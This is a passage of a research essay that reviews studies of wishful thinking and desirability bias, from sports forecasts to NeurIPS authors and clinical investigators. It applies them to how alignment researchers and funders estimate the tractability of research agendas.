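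The effect therefore does not require chance or nearly impossible questions. The guessing account may still explain the card results, but it does not easily explain why people favoured their own robot when the full count settled the winner and they had seen some of the evidence. However, the main results cover only outcome predictions, so they do not show whether people's probabilities rose too.

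### "Will win" and "more likely to win"

In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues compared predictions with likelihood judgments for real sporting events. They assigned each of 269 students a team by coin toss, promised them a candy bar if that team won, and showed them footage of a close college basketball game. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but was one point behind. Half the students said which team would win, and 75% of them named their own. The others said which team was more likely to win, and 49% of them named their own. Both questions offered the same two choices, so the form of the answer could not explain the gap.

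The wording of the question seems to matter. In another study, 101 people rated whether a coworker who asked about a football match wanted an assessment or a hunch. They thought "Which team will win?" was more of a request for a hunch than "Which team is more likely to win?", but the difference was modest.

The race study found that likelihood judgments can also be biased. Its 314 students followed an obstacle race in still pictures, with one runner, Hobie, always slightly ahead of another, Cody. Students whose runner lost would have to write about a time they had lost something. The table shows how many expected Hobie to win.

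| Question | Students who wanted Hobie to win | Students who wanted Cody to win | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will win? | 83% | 18% | 65 |
| Who is more likely to win? | 85% | 56% | 29 |
| Who is more likely to win, on a six-point scale? | 84% | 60% | 24 |

Asking about likelihood instead of asking for a prediction cut the bias by more than half but did not remove it. The form of the question affected only the answers of students who wanted Cody, the runner in second place, to win. Most of them predicted that Cody would win, but fewer than half judged Cody more likely to win. The same thing happened in a follow-up with 354 people who all had Cody as their runner.

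Park and colleagues do not know why likelihood judgments were biased in the race study but not in the basketball study. One difference is that students in the race study knew in advance that they would have to make a forecast, which may have affected how they took in the evidence. If so, that would fit with Klein's dot-counting contest, in which the bias appeared only once people had a result to interpret, and with Little and Nunnari's finding that people's views shifted more when they knew before reading which side they would argue.

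A funder who asks researchers for likelihoods may get more accurate forecasts but learn less about what the researchers will do. In the basketball study, the students' choices, which were measured separately, closely followed the pattern of their predictions. A researcher might give her agenda a realistic 40% chance on a form and still plan her next three years as though it will succeed.

### A season of football forecasts

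People may not want candy bars and small payments the way they want things that matter to them. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, studied American football fans, who already cared about the results. They analysed the forecasts of 386 fans who predicted the winner and the points margin of each game in at least 14 weeks of the 17-week 2008 season. Fans earned money for accuracy and could check their earnings on a website.

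Fans predicted that their favourite team would win about 69% of its games, although these teams won only half. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite, and still 16 points more likely after the researchers adjusted for bookmakers' expectations, the actual result, the team's quality and how well the fan knew the team. Fans also tended to make more optimistic predictions about other teams they liked. Half the sample rated each week how much they wanted their team to win a particular game, and those who wanted it more were more likely to predict a win.

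The bias was largest in close games. When bookmakers' figures implied an even chance, fans predicted a win for their favourite about 70% of the time. They may have given their team less than a 70% chance, because a fan who puts it at 51% should predict a win every time. When the odds are nearly even, a tiny rise in belief can therefore cause a large rise in predicted wins. But fans were also optimistic about points margins, where a tiny rise in belief should change the prediction only slightly.

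Fans were as optimistic after four months of results as after four weeks. Their predictions about their favourite team came to match the pattern of its wins and losses more closely, but they still expected too many wins. An alignment researcher could similarly get better at telling which of her experiments will work while continuing to overestimate how many will.

Unlike the laboratory studies, this one could not assign people's wishes at random. Fans may also have predicted wins out of loyalty rather than belief. Massey and colleagues think loyalty is an unlikely explanation, because the bias extended to teams that fans merely liked and disappeared when a fan's favourite team was very likely or very unlikely to win.

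### Shocks and losses

Wishful thinking can also be a way to avoid worrying about something bad. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested this in five experiments with 1,714 participants. In each trial, a participant saw one of two types of pattern, such as stripes tilted in different directions, and earned a bonus for identifying it correctly. After one type, but not the other, she had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or, in the later experiments, of losing money. Her answer did not change this risk, so she had no reason to misreport what she saw. The researchers varied which type carried the risk, so that a general tendency to see one type could not explain the results.

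The experiments measured wishful thinking as accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on harmful ones. Someone who identified 80% of the harmless patterns and 70% of the harmful ones correctly would score 10 points. Participants were less accurate on harmful patterns in every experiment that threatened them with a shock or a loss, and the gap was wider when the patterns were harder to tell apart.

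Paying more for accuracy helped only when people could use the extra effort to learn more. In the first three experiments, bonuses up to 200 times as large made people concentrate harder but didn't make them more accurate or less prone to wishful thinking. In the fourth, participants could look for as long as they liked, and larger bonuses reduced wishful thinking, specifically among those who put in more effort and became more accurate.

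The fifth experiment, with 600 people, presented the same kind of payment as either a loss or a gain. Those facing losses showed wishful thinking, while those hoping for gains were slightly pessimistic. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that earlier laboratory results were mixed because nearly all of those experiments used gains.

It is less clear that more anxiety produces more wishful thinking. More anxious participants showed more wishful thinking, but when the researchers increased the possible losses, participants reported more anxiety without a statistically significant rise in wishful thinking. *Anxiety Drives Wishful Thinking to Risky Levels*, Neuroscience News' repost of the University of Amsterdam's announcement of the study, nevertheless presents the effect as unequivocal. The results also do not establish what participants believed. Someone who is unsure what she saw and guesses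 the harmless pattern would get the same score as someone whose fear changed what she saw.

### Separating preference from prior belief

Experimenters can randomly assign which pattern a participant fears, but not political convictions or years of commitment to a theory, so differences in prior beliefs could also explain the results. For a similar reason, Druckman and McGrath (2019) conclude in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* that the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change is "not so clear".

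In four studies with 4,010 participants, Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked people to evaluate politically relevant science, hid the results from some of them, and compared the blinded and unblinded evaluations (*Of preferences and priors*). Celniker's 2022 dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, also studied blinding and reached the conclusion in its title.

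A blinded rating shows roughly how a reader would judge a study's methods if she had no preference about the result. If she rates the same methods lower after learning that the result went against her side, the result must have changed her judgment. But if the result surprised her, the drop could come from her prior beliefs rather than her preference.

To separate the effect of wanting a result from the effect of expecting it, researchers would have to compare people who expected the same result but wanted different ones. Suppose two alignment researchers both give a debate experiment a 60% chance of success, and only one of them works on debate. They rate its methods equally before they see the results. The experiment then succeeds, and the debate researcher raises her rating much more than her colleague. Since they had the same expectations, her preference becomes a more likely explanation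 for the difference.

### What carries over to estimates of tractability

A funder should get a more realistic answer by asking how likely debate is to work than by asking "Will debate work?", which invites a hopeful guess. Vague words can also mislead readers. In an experiment that Krizan and Windschitl describe, most participants took another person's "likely" to mean a higher chance when the outcome would win them money than when it would lose them money. A researcher who hopes an agenda will succeed may similarly read too much into a reviewer's "promising".

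Tractability, however, is an amount of progress rather than an outcome or a probability. The closest evidence comes from football fans, whose predicted points margins were too optimistic, so asking researchers for a number is unlikely to remove the bias by itself.

The pooled effect from contests and other real-world events, 0.20 standard deviations, gives a rough idea of how large the bias might be among alignment researchers. If their estimates of an agenda's chance of success had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect of that size would raise a hopeful researcher's estimate by four points. The true figure could be very different, since effects in the pooled experiments ranged from large and optimistic to small and pessimistic.

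Ambiguous evidence should make the bias worse. The bias was strongest for evenly matched cars, close football games and patterns that were hard to tell apart. In another experiment, people made more wishful predictions when the experimenters described the chance of drawing a card as 10–50% rather than 20–40%, although the midpoint was the same. Much of the evidence on alignment agendas is at least this ambiguous. The bias should therefore affect estimates of whether debate will work on systems that do not exist yet more than estimates of whether a tool will pass a test next month.

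The football results suggest the bias may be smaller for long shots. But even a small error can matter a lot when the chance of success is low. If hope raises an estimate from 5% to 8%, the agenda's expected benefit appears 60% higher.

Most participants in these experiments were students, online workers or sports fans, and they were not making forecasts about their own profession. Knowing a subject well does not seem to be enough to prevent the bias, since the football fans followed their teams closely. There is less evidence about professionals. Krizan and Windschitl cite a study in which investment managers tended to expect the outcomes they preferred, but the finding was only a correlation. Park and colleagues describe a study of oil-exploration experts, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed while giving it less than a 30% chance. Nobody varied what the experts wanted, so hope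 may not have been the cause, but their predictions conflicted with their probabilities in much the same way as the students' did.

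## How scientists judge work in which they have a stake

Scientists might be less prone to wishful thinking than students or football fans, since they learn to test their beliefs against evidence and expect colleagues to check their work. Researchers have studied this by comparing scientists' conclusions with their political or religious views, and by scoring their forecasts about their own projects. Clinical investigators and machine learning researchers greatly overestimated how well their own work would do, so expertise does not prevent overoptimism. It is much less clear how much of it comes from desire.

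### One dataset, 71 teams

In 2018, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke invited researchers to join an experiment in which 71 teams, with 158 members, used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions, health care and unemployment benefits. Before starting, each researcher said whether their country's immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Every team first reproduced a published finding that immigration had no effect, then extended the analysis however it thought best. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, and their results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

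Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, checked whether the results matched the researchers' opinions. They classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. On average, the pro-immigration teams estimated that support for social programmes rises by 1.4 percentage points when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point, while the anti-immigration teams estimated that support falls by 1.9 points. Adjusting for the teams' disciplines, skills, experience and size widened the gap from 3.3 points to 8.5.

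The teams reached different results because they built different models. They had to decide, for example, whether to combine the survey's questions on jobs, health and housing into one measure, and whether to count all the immigrants living in a country or only each year's net arrivals. No single choice made much difference, but combinations of five choices accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that tended to give the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive. An interpretability team that tests its own tool has similar freedom to choose which models to examine, which faults to plant and what counts as detecting one.

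Other participants also graded the teams' models from written descriptions, without knowing which team had built each model or what results it gave. On average, they gave the highest grades to teams with moderate opinions. The teams with strong opinions may have used worse methods, or the graders may have preferred conventional ones.

Because every team had the same question and the same data, differences in the available evidence cannot explain the gap. Differences in prior beliefs are also a less likely explanation than usual, because the gap remained when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for how strongly researchers had believed beforehand that immigration reduces support. A survey answer is only a rough measure of a prior, however. Borjas and Breznau also could not assign opinions at random, so something else correlated with researchers' views on immigration may have affected which models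 they chose. Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory because the original experiment was not designed to test for ideological bias, and they warn that nine anti-immigration teams are too few for a reliable estimate.

It is also uncertain which result each side wanted. Borjas and Breznau treat rising support for social programmes as the favourable outcome for supporters of immigration. But a commenter on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the study, noted that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for such programmes.

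### The dispute over the immigration study

Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke originally concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results they reached, after adjusting for the choices each team made in building its models. Borjas and Breznau argue that this adjustment hid the effect of researchers' opinions, because opinions influence results through those choices.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the association is a statistical artefact. They say that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the pattern, and that correcting the error makes the effect statistically insignificant. According to the blog post, each of these teams was the only one in its disciplinary category. A model that adjusts for discipline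 compares teams within the same category, so the only team in a category does not contribute to the estimate.

Auspurg and Brüderl also object that the large gap appears only after Borjas and Breznau adjust for discipline. Borjas and Breznau made this adjustment because disciplines differ in both methods and politics. Auspurg and Brüderl think this does not explain why the adjustment should widen the gap, and warn that such a pattern often means the model is wrong.

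Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is false and that they see no reason to change their conclusions. They found an effect in 88% of 883 models that recombined their own specifications, using a lenient threshold for statistical significance. According to the blog post, Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of 84 models, most of which used different disciplinary categories, weights or adjustments. Whether ideology appears to matter therefore depends on which models an analyst considers reasonable. Until someone repeats the experiment with more teams, the study is weak evidence that preferences affect results.

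### Religious and secular scholars

Rainero, Stolz and Luijkx (2026) asked a similar question in *The Faith Factor* about research on secularization theory, which holds that religion declines as societies modernize. They surveyed the religious beliefs and practices of scholars who had published on the theory, then classified those scholars' articles by whether they supported it.

The sample of 949 articles by 703 scholars was much larger than the immigration study's. About 46% of the articles supported the theory. In the doctoral thesis that includes the study, *(Non-)Religious Bias in Secularization Research*, Rainero reports that the most religious scholars were 19 percentage points less likely than the least religious to support the theory in an article, and 24 points less likely to believe it personally. These figures adjust for the methods each article used, the region and religion it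 covered, and its author's discipline, among other things. The pattern also held among quantitative articles alone, which use more standardised measures.

This result has held up better than the immigration result. A commenter on the journal's website reran the analysis and reproduced the finding, but saw a step rather than a gradual slope. Scholars in the lower half of the religiosity scale were about equally likely to report secularization, while those in the upper half were about 18 points less likely to. The commenter suggests most scholars may be objective while a few with strong commitments distort their findings, though a step in the averages could have other causes.

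The study does not show that wishful thinking caused the difference. Unlike the immigration teams, these scholars chose their own questions and data, and adjusting for region and religion removes only part of the effect of that choice. Rainero and colleagues cannot tell whether religious scholars, secular scholars or both are biased, and they cannot completely rule out that scholars' conclusions affected how religious they are. For example, a scholar whose research convinces her that religion is declining might lose some of her own faith. Religious scholars may also mix mostly with religious people and find it hard to imagine religion declining, whatever they hope.

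The researchers counted an article as opposing the theory if it documented religious decline but rejected secularization as the explanation, so some of the gap may reflect how scholars interpret evidence rather than what they find. The classifications were also not fully consistent. In a check of 80 articles, two people classifying the same article agreed 84% of the time.

Trials that compare psychotherapies tend to favour the one the investigators prefer, a pattern known as the allegiance effect. Psychotherapy researchers have long argued about its cause. Some blame bias in how investigators design and run their trials, for example if they train therapists more carefully in their favourite method. Others point out that a clinician may prefer a therapy because she has seen it work, in which case an unbiased trial would favour it too. Both explanations could also apply when alignment researchers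 get good results for their own agendas.

### Judging other people's results

Randomly varying a study's conclusion avoids some of these problems. Borjas and Breznau describe a 1975 experiment in which psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The two versions of the manuscript were identical except that the activists had better well-being than other students in one and worse in the other. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had better well-being. In a more recent experiment, Norwegian researchers judged the same research design to be better when its conclusion supported left-liberal views.

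Rainero ran an experiment with 809 scholars who had published on secularization. Each read two short abstracts and rated from 1 to 7 how interesting, convincing, publishable and important the research was. One, on secularization, concluded either that religion was declining or becoming more individual. Religious and secular scholars rated the two versions about equally.

The other abstract had two versions, one reporting that religious people care more about the environment than others do and one reporting no difference. Here the scholars' own religiosity did matter to their ratings. The least religious rated the version that favoured religion about 0.3 points lower than the neutral version, while the most religious rated it about 0.4 points higher.

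Rainero suggests that scholars who know a subject well rely less on their personal beliefs when they judge research on it. But only the abstract on the environment presented religion as good for society, so the experiment cannot show whether knowledge made scholars rely less on their beliefs or whether the secularization abstract gave them less to like or dislike. The environment result is also fragile, because Rainero had planned to use eight ratings but used four, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the only measure was whether scholars wanted to read the full paper. As in the earlier studies of political evidence, religious scholars may have rated the favourable finding more highly because they expected it, rather than because they wanted it.

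Rainero's two studies suggest that preferences may matter more when scholars produce research than when they judge it. Religious scholars published less support for secularization but did not rate an abstract lower for supporting it. A debate researcher might similarly judge other teams' experiments fairly but make choices in her own experiments that favour debate.

### Investigators forecasting their own trials

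The studies so far compare conclusions on questions whose answers nobody knows. Scientists' forecasts about their own projects allow a better test, because they can eventually be checked against whether the projects succeeded.

*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of the lead investigators of newly registered trials. They were asked to estimate three probabilities: that their trial would find a statistically significant benefit from the treatment, that it would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would finish on time. Of 4,443 investigators, 740 replied. The table covers the trials whose outcomes Benjamin and colleagues could establish by June 2019.

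| Outcome | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit from the treatment | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Planned number of patients recruited | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Trial finished on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. An investigator who gives a trial an 80% chance of success scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Anyone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The investigators did no better than that when forecasting their scientific results, and did much worse on recruitment and timing.

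Better knowledge and extra effort cannot explain these errors, because neither makes forecasts too high. The planning fallacy probably explains much of the error about timing. Only 27% of 7,327 similar completed trials had finished on time, so the average forecast of 72% was far too high even by that more generous standard. Desire alone does not easily explain why forecasts were about 59 points too high for timing but only 16 points too high for results, since investigators presumably wanted a positive result at least as much as they wanted to finish on schedule.

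The 16-point excess for scientific results is closer to what a tractability estimate involves. Desire may have contributed, but so may the way investigators choose treatments. An investigator who can test only one of several will usually pick the one that looks best and, like the researchers in the five-agenda example, tend to overrate it. Some investigators may also have misunderstood the statistics. More than a fifth gave their trial at least a 90% chance of showing a significant benefit. Researchers often design trials to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if the treatment works as well as they assume. Even an investigator certain that it works that well should therefore rarely give an estimate above 80%.

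The investigators had some insight into their results. If one trial succeeded and another failed, there was about a 76% chance that the successful trial's investigator had given the higher forecast, compared with 50% for random guessing. For forecasts of whether trials would finish on time, the figure was only 55%. The investigators' forecasts of success could therefore have helped a funder judge which treatments were more promising, even though their probabilities were too high on average.

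Only 17% of the investigators replied, and many trials had not reported results when the analysis began. Benjamin and colleagues did not pay investigators for accurate forecasts, and they note that some may have felt obliged to sound confident about their own trials. If so, the forecasts exaggerate how optimistic the investigators were. A researcher who tells a funder how likely her agenda is to succeed has an even stronger reason to sound confident, because the funder may act on her answer.

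### Authors predicting whether their papers will be accepted

The evidence closest to alignment research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked everyone who had submitted a paper in 2021 for the probability that the conference would accept it. They told authors that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years, and received 9,907 forecasts covering 6,278 papers.

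Authors' median forecast of their own paper's chance of acceptance was 70%, and the average was 68%. The conference accepted 25.8% of all submissions, and 27% of the forecasts were for papers it accepted. More than one forecast in 20 put the chance at 100%. Low forecasts were fairly accurate, but above 35% a higher forecast did not mean a better chance of acceptance.

The card players mostly repeated the odds they knew, but the NeurIPS authors' median answer was more than three times the figure they had just read. An author can always believe that her paper is better than most, whereas a card player has no reason to think that her draw differs from anyone else's. Asking researchers for a probability and telling them a past success rate may therefore do little to correct their estimates of their own agendas.

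The survey opened four days after the submission deadline, which rules out several other explanations. The planning fallacy could not apply, and authors could do little more for their papers except answer the reviewers. Private knowledge cannot justify an average forecast of 68% when only about a quarter of papers are accepted, though some authors surely had good reasons to expect acceptance.

Causes other than desire remain possible. Authors know the strengths of their own papers much better than those of competing ones, so they may have underestimated the competition. The trivia contestants who expected their teammate to win on easy topics made a similar mistake. Like the clinical investigators, authors may also have chosen the projects that looked best and overrated them. Although Rastogi and colleagues promised confidentiality, an author who feared that reviewers might see her answer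 had a reason to exaggerate. The survey covered only about 27% of possible author-paper pairs, so those who replied may have differed from those who did not.

The average forecast at NeurIPS was about 41 percentage points too high, roughly ten times the four-point effect of desire estimated earlier from experiments on contests and other real-world events. This suggests that most of the excess had other causes, unless desire has a far stronger effect when careers are at stake.

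The authors erred partly by treating acceptance as more predictable than it is. The conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which made different decisions on 23% of them. When two co-authors each ranked a pair of papers they had written together, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time. With this much disagreement, few authors could have had good reason to be nearly certain of the outcome.

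Rastogi and colleagues also asked authors whether the reviews had changed their opinion of their paper. In more than 30% of the responses about papers the conference later rejected, authors said their opinion had improved. Some may have read the reviews selectively, but others may have received praise that wasn't enough to get the paper accepted. The response rate was only 12%, so the true share could be quite different.

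### Whether experience helps

More experienced researchers were somewhat better at forecasting whether NeurIPS would accept their papers, but their forecasts were still poor. Rastogi and colleagues used authors' roles in the reviewing process as a rough guide to seniority. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.33 for authors invited to oversee reviewers and 0.36 for those invited to review, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than the remaining authors. But someone who knew nothing about the papers and gave each a 25% chance of acceptance would have scored about 0.19, better than any of these groups.

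Rastogi and colleagues describe an earlier survey with a similar result. In 60 responses from authors at two engineering education conferences, about three-quarters of the authors rated their own paper above the reviewers' average. Senior academics predicted their reviews no more accurately than junior academics did.

Neither survey included forecasts of the same papers by uninvolved experts, so neither can show whether having a stake made the authors more optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues mention a study of three neurology trials, which found that neurologists helping to run the trials were no more optimistic about the treatments than independent experts were. Both groups may still have hoped that the treatments would work, since anyone who treats patients has reason to want that. Three trials are also too few to rule out an effect of having a stake. But the experts' forecasts tended to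 be overconfident, so a funder cannot assume that an uninvolved specialist will give an accurate estimate.

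## Why the bias could be larger or smaller in alignment research

Desirability bias may be larger in alignment research than in most fields. Wishes affect people's judgments more when evidence is weak, and evidence about AI systems that nobody has built yet is weak. Judging an agenda also takes many steps, and if the same wish biases every step, small errors could add up to a large one. Each part of this argument has some support but also faces a good objection.

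### Weak evidence and late answers

In the electric-shock experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, wishful thinking came to 2.4 percentage points on the easiest patterns and about 8 on the hardest. Their model includes the clarity of the evidence:

wishful thinking = 2σqZ ÷ (M + 2λ)

Z is how bad the feared outcome would be, q is its probability after a harmful pattern, and σ is how much the person minds dreading it. M is the reward for accuracy, and λ is the mental difficulty of self-deception, which rises as the evidence gets clearer.

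This formula suggests that the bias should be especially large in alignment research, because a catastrophe is far worse than a shock, researchers seldom earn anything for accurate forecasts, and the evidence is unclear. However, only the prediction about unclear evidence held up in every experiment. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 increased wishful thinking by about 2.7 points, which could be due to chance, so the high stakes in alignment give little reason to expect a very large bias.

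Weak evidence doesn't always make people optimistic. The participants who hoped for gains were slightly pessimistic, and a researcher who sees her agenda as a route to a better future may resemble them. One who sees it as a way to prevent disaster may be more like the participants who faced losses.

The long wait for answers may matter as much as the weak evidence. In *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, Drobner (2022) gave 200 students an IQ test and then an imperfect hint about how they ranked in a group of four. Half knew they would learn their true rank at the end of the session, and half knew they never would. The table shows how strongly they responded to the hint, where 1 means they updated as much as Bayes' rule requires.

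| What students expected | Response to good news | Response to bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Never to learn their rank | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| To learn it at the end | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Students who would never learn their rank on a test almost ignored bad news about it. They also rated the test about one point more important on a seven-point scale if their news had been good than if it had been bad. Similarly, an alignment researcher who gets a good result on a benchmark might decide that the benchmark measures what matters.

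Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reproduced these results from the original data, but when they excluded students who had made basic updating errors, several of the main estimates lost statistical significance. Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2025), in *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, made participants wait four weeks to learn their true rank, and found that participants still gave bad news less weight than good. These students were judging their own ability rather than forecasting an event. Still, if a month's delay lets people discount bad news, the years before anyone can test an agenda on far more capable systems should too.

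### Which agendas get quick feedback

Some alignment work has better evidence than the rest, because researchers can now run many experiments on current models. Kahneman had mostly studied the failures of expert intuition and Klein its successes, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on when to trust it. There must be observable signs that reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have learned them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. An experienced fire commander can sense that a building is about to collapse, because burning buildings give warning signs and he has seen many fires. Political experts, by contrast, predicted long-term events no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

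Nobody has seen an agenda succeed or fail at aligning a superintelligent system, so researchers have had no chance to learn the warning signs. Judgments of an agenda's ultimate chances therefore can't rest on that kind of experience, but judgments about the next experiment may. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes a similar distinction between research that experiments or formal methods can check and "conceptual" research, which is harder to evaluate. In the discussion of that paper, he compares much alignment work to biology, physics and computer science, where he thinks people evaluate results better than they do in philosophy or futurism.

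Each of the five agendas described at the start gets some quick feedback, but it leaves a different question open.

| Agenda | What researchers can find out soon | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Whether a tool finds faults planted in a model | Whether it finds faults nobody planted in a far more capable model |
| Debate | Whether human judges reach the right answer on questions with known answers | Whether they can judge systems that argue much better than people |
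| Eliciting latent knowledge | Whether a method recovers facts that the researchers already know | Whether it works when nobody can check the answer |
| Automated alignment research | Whether an agent's fix passes a benchmark chosen in advance | Whether its work on vaguer problems is sound |
| Agent foundations | Whether a proof is valid | Whether its definitions fit real AI systems |

Agent foundations probably gets the least useful feedback, because a valid proof doesn't help make a system safe if its definitions are wrong. If weak feedback makes wishful thinking worse, the bias should be largest in agent foundations and smallest in work on fixing known faults.

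But good feedback on small questions could make people overconfident about large ones. Kahneman and Klein call skill at some parts of a job but not others "fractionated expertise." For example, auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman was especially concerned that success at short-term judgments, on which professionals get plenty of feedback, can make them too sure of their long-term judgments, on which they get very little. An interpretability researcher whose hunches about next month's experiments keep proving right may trust her hunch about the next ten years just as much. A funder could learn little from her confidence, because confidence often depends on whether the evidence fits together rather than on how good it is.

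Klein studied weather forecasters and engineers, who seemed less prone to this. They get clear feedback and face direct consequences for mistakes, and they tend to refuse questions outside their competence. Alignment researchers can't easily refuse such questions, because funders have to ask somebody about the long term.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who was often right about which patients would develop typhoid, because he infected them by feeling their tongues without washing his hands. Similarly, a prominent researcher who predicts that an agenda will flourish may steer students and grants towards it, then take the resulting papers as evidence that she was right.

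### How small biases could compound

Seth Herd, who studied the neuroscience of biased reasoning before moving to alignment in 2022, argues in his 2026 essay *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that measured effects understate the bias. Experiments tend to capture only one stage of thinking, while a judgment about alignment passes through several, each of which influences the next.

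Ruth, the interpretability lead from the earlier examples, could go wrong at five stages when she estimates her agenda's chances. She frames the question, perhaps by asking what could stop her tools from working rather than what would have to go right. She selects papers to read, judges their quality, and later remembers some better than others. She also relies on colleagues who have been through the same stages. Herd describes an experiment on political arguments in which knowledgeable people with strong views spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly finding fault with them, even though the experimenters had told them to be objective.

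Herd gives each stage a number by which bias multiplies the odds of the favoured conclusion. His figures for two kinds of thinker are:

| Stage | Careful to read both sides | Typical thinker | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a framing | 1.25 | 1.25 | "Pure wild guess" |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1 | 1.9 | People chose agreeable sources almost twice as often as disagreeable ones |
| Judging evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | People typically rated agreeable evidence 8–16% higher |
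| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | About 10% better recall in some studies, none or the reverse in others |
| The same four stages, through other people | 1.7 | 3.1 | A guess that social effects are about as large as individual ones |

Herd estimates that bias would raise a justified 50% to 69% for the careful reader and 86% for the typical thinker. These figures include a reduction because the biases will not always push the same way. He stresses that the numbers are very rough and invites readers to substitute their own. They cover confirmation bias from every cause, including prior beliefs, so desire would account for only part of the effect.

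A simpler version shows how small biases compound. Suppose the evidence justifies a 20% chance of success, or odds of 0.25, and each of Ruth's five stages multiplies the odds by 1.25. Her estimate rises to 24%, 28%, 33%, 38% and then 43%. No single stage adds more than about five points, but together they roughly triple the odds (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05). The total rise of 23 points is far larger than the four points suggested by the pooled experiments on contests and other real-world events.

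### Whether the stages really multiply

The calculation assumes that the five biases are separate, all push upwards and go uncorrected. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Odds multiplied by | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate upward tilts, none corrected | 3.05 | 43% |
| Two of the five are really the same tilt | 2.44 | 38% |
| One stage tilts downwards instead | 1.95 | 33% |
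| Two stages tilt downwards instead | 1.25 | 24% |
| Ruth removes two-thirds of every tilt | 1.49 | 27% |

The effects of desirability bias on memory and on judging evidence probably partly overlap. When Ruth judges a critical paper, she draws on whatever counterarguments she remembers, so the effect measured in an experiment on judging evidence already includes part of the memory effect. Multiplying the two effects would count that part twice.

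Bias at one stage could also replace bias at another. If Ruth has read only supportive papers and reached an estimate she is comfortable with, say 30%, she may feel little need to dismiss her critics. In Little's model, a wish of a given strength multiplies the odds by a fixed total amount, and nothing suggests that this amount grows with the number of stages. No study has measured a bias through all five stages, so nobody knows whether biases at different stages multiply, overlap or replace each other.

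Converting the laboratory results into odds is another weak point, because rating evidence 12% higher need not multiply the odds of a conclusion by 1.12. If it means treating the evidence as 12% stronger on a logarithmic scale, a weak result that should multiply the odds by 1.5 would multiply them by 1.57, an excess of 5%. A body of evidence that should multiply them by 10 would multiply them by about 13.2, an excess of 32%. The same bias in judging papers could therefore have a small or large effect on the odds, depending on the total strength of the evidence.

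Longer reasoning also gives Ruth more chances to find her mistakes. A colleague may object to her framing, or an experiment may fail. Suppose she sees a result that is 20 times more likely if her agenda cannot work than if it can. If she accepts it at face value, her estimate drops from 43% to 4%, while an unbiased colleague's drops from 20% to 1%. Their odds would still differ by a factor of three, but the difference would now rarely affect a grant decision. This correction works best where tests are decisive, which again favours agendas with quick feedback. Few results are decisive in research on what *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success.

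Colleagues can also make the problem worse by adopting each other's estimates. If three people adopt a respected researcher's estimate of 40%, a funder who asks all four will hear one opinion four times and may mistake it for a consensus. Herd thinks this double-counting is a serious problem in alignment, but he left it out of his figures because he couldn't estimate its size.

The clinical investigators' average forecast of a significant benefit in their own trials implied odds about 1.9 times too high, and the NeurIPS authors' average forecast of their own papers' acceptance implied odds nearly 6 times too high. A threefold error is therefore believable, though desire may have caused only part of the error in those forecasts.

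### Motives for pessimism

In the examples so far, Ruth has wanted her agenda to succeed. Researchers usually have reasons to want this, since success might avert a disaster, bring in grants and keep their teams employed. But some have reasons to want a low estimate. Herd suggests people may become attached to a theory, a group, or an image of themselves as farsighted and willing to face doom. A researcher who has warned for ten years that alignment is nearly impossible would lose some of her reputation if debate turned out to work.

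Competition for funding can also lower researchers' estimates of rival agendas. If interpretability and debate teams apply to the same fund, each gains when the funder thinks less of the other. An interpretability researcher might then overestimate the tractability of her own agenda and underestimate that of debate, while her average estimate across the two stayed about right.

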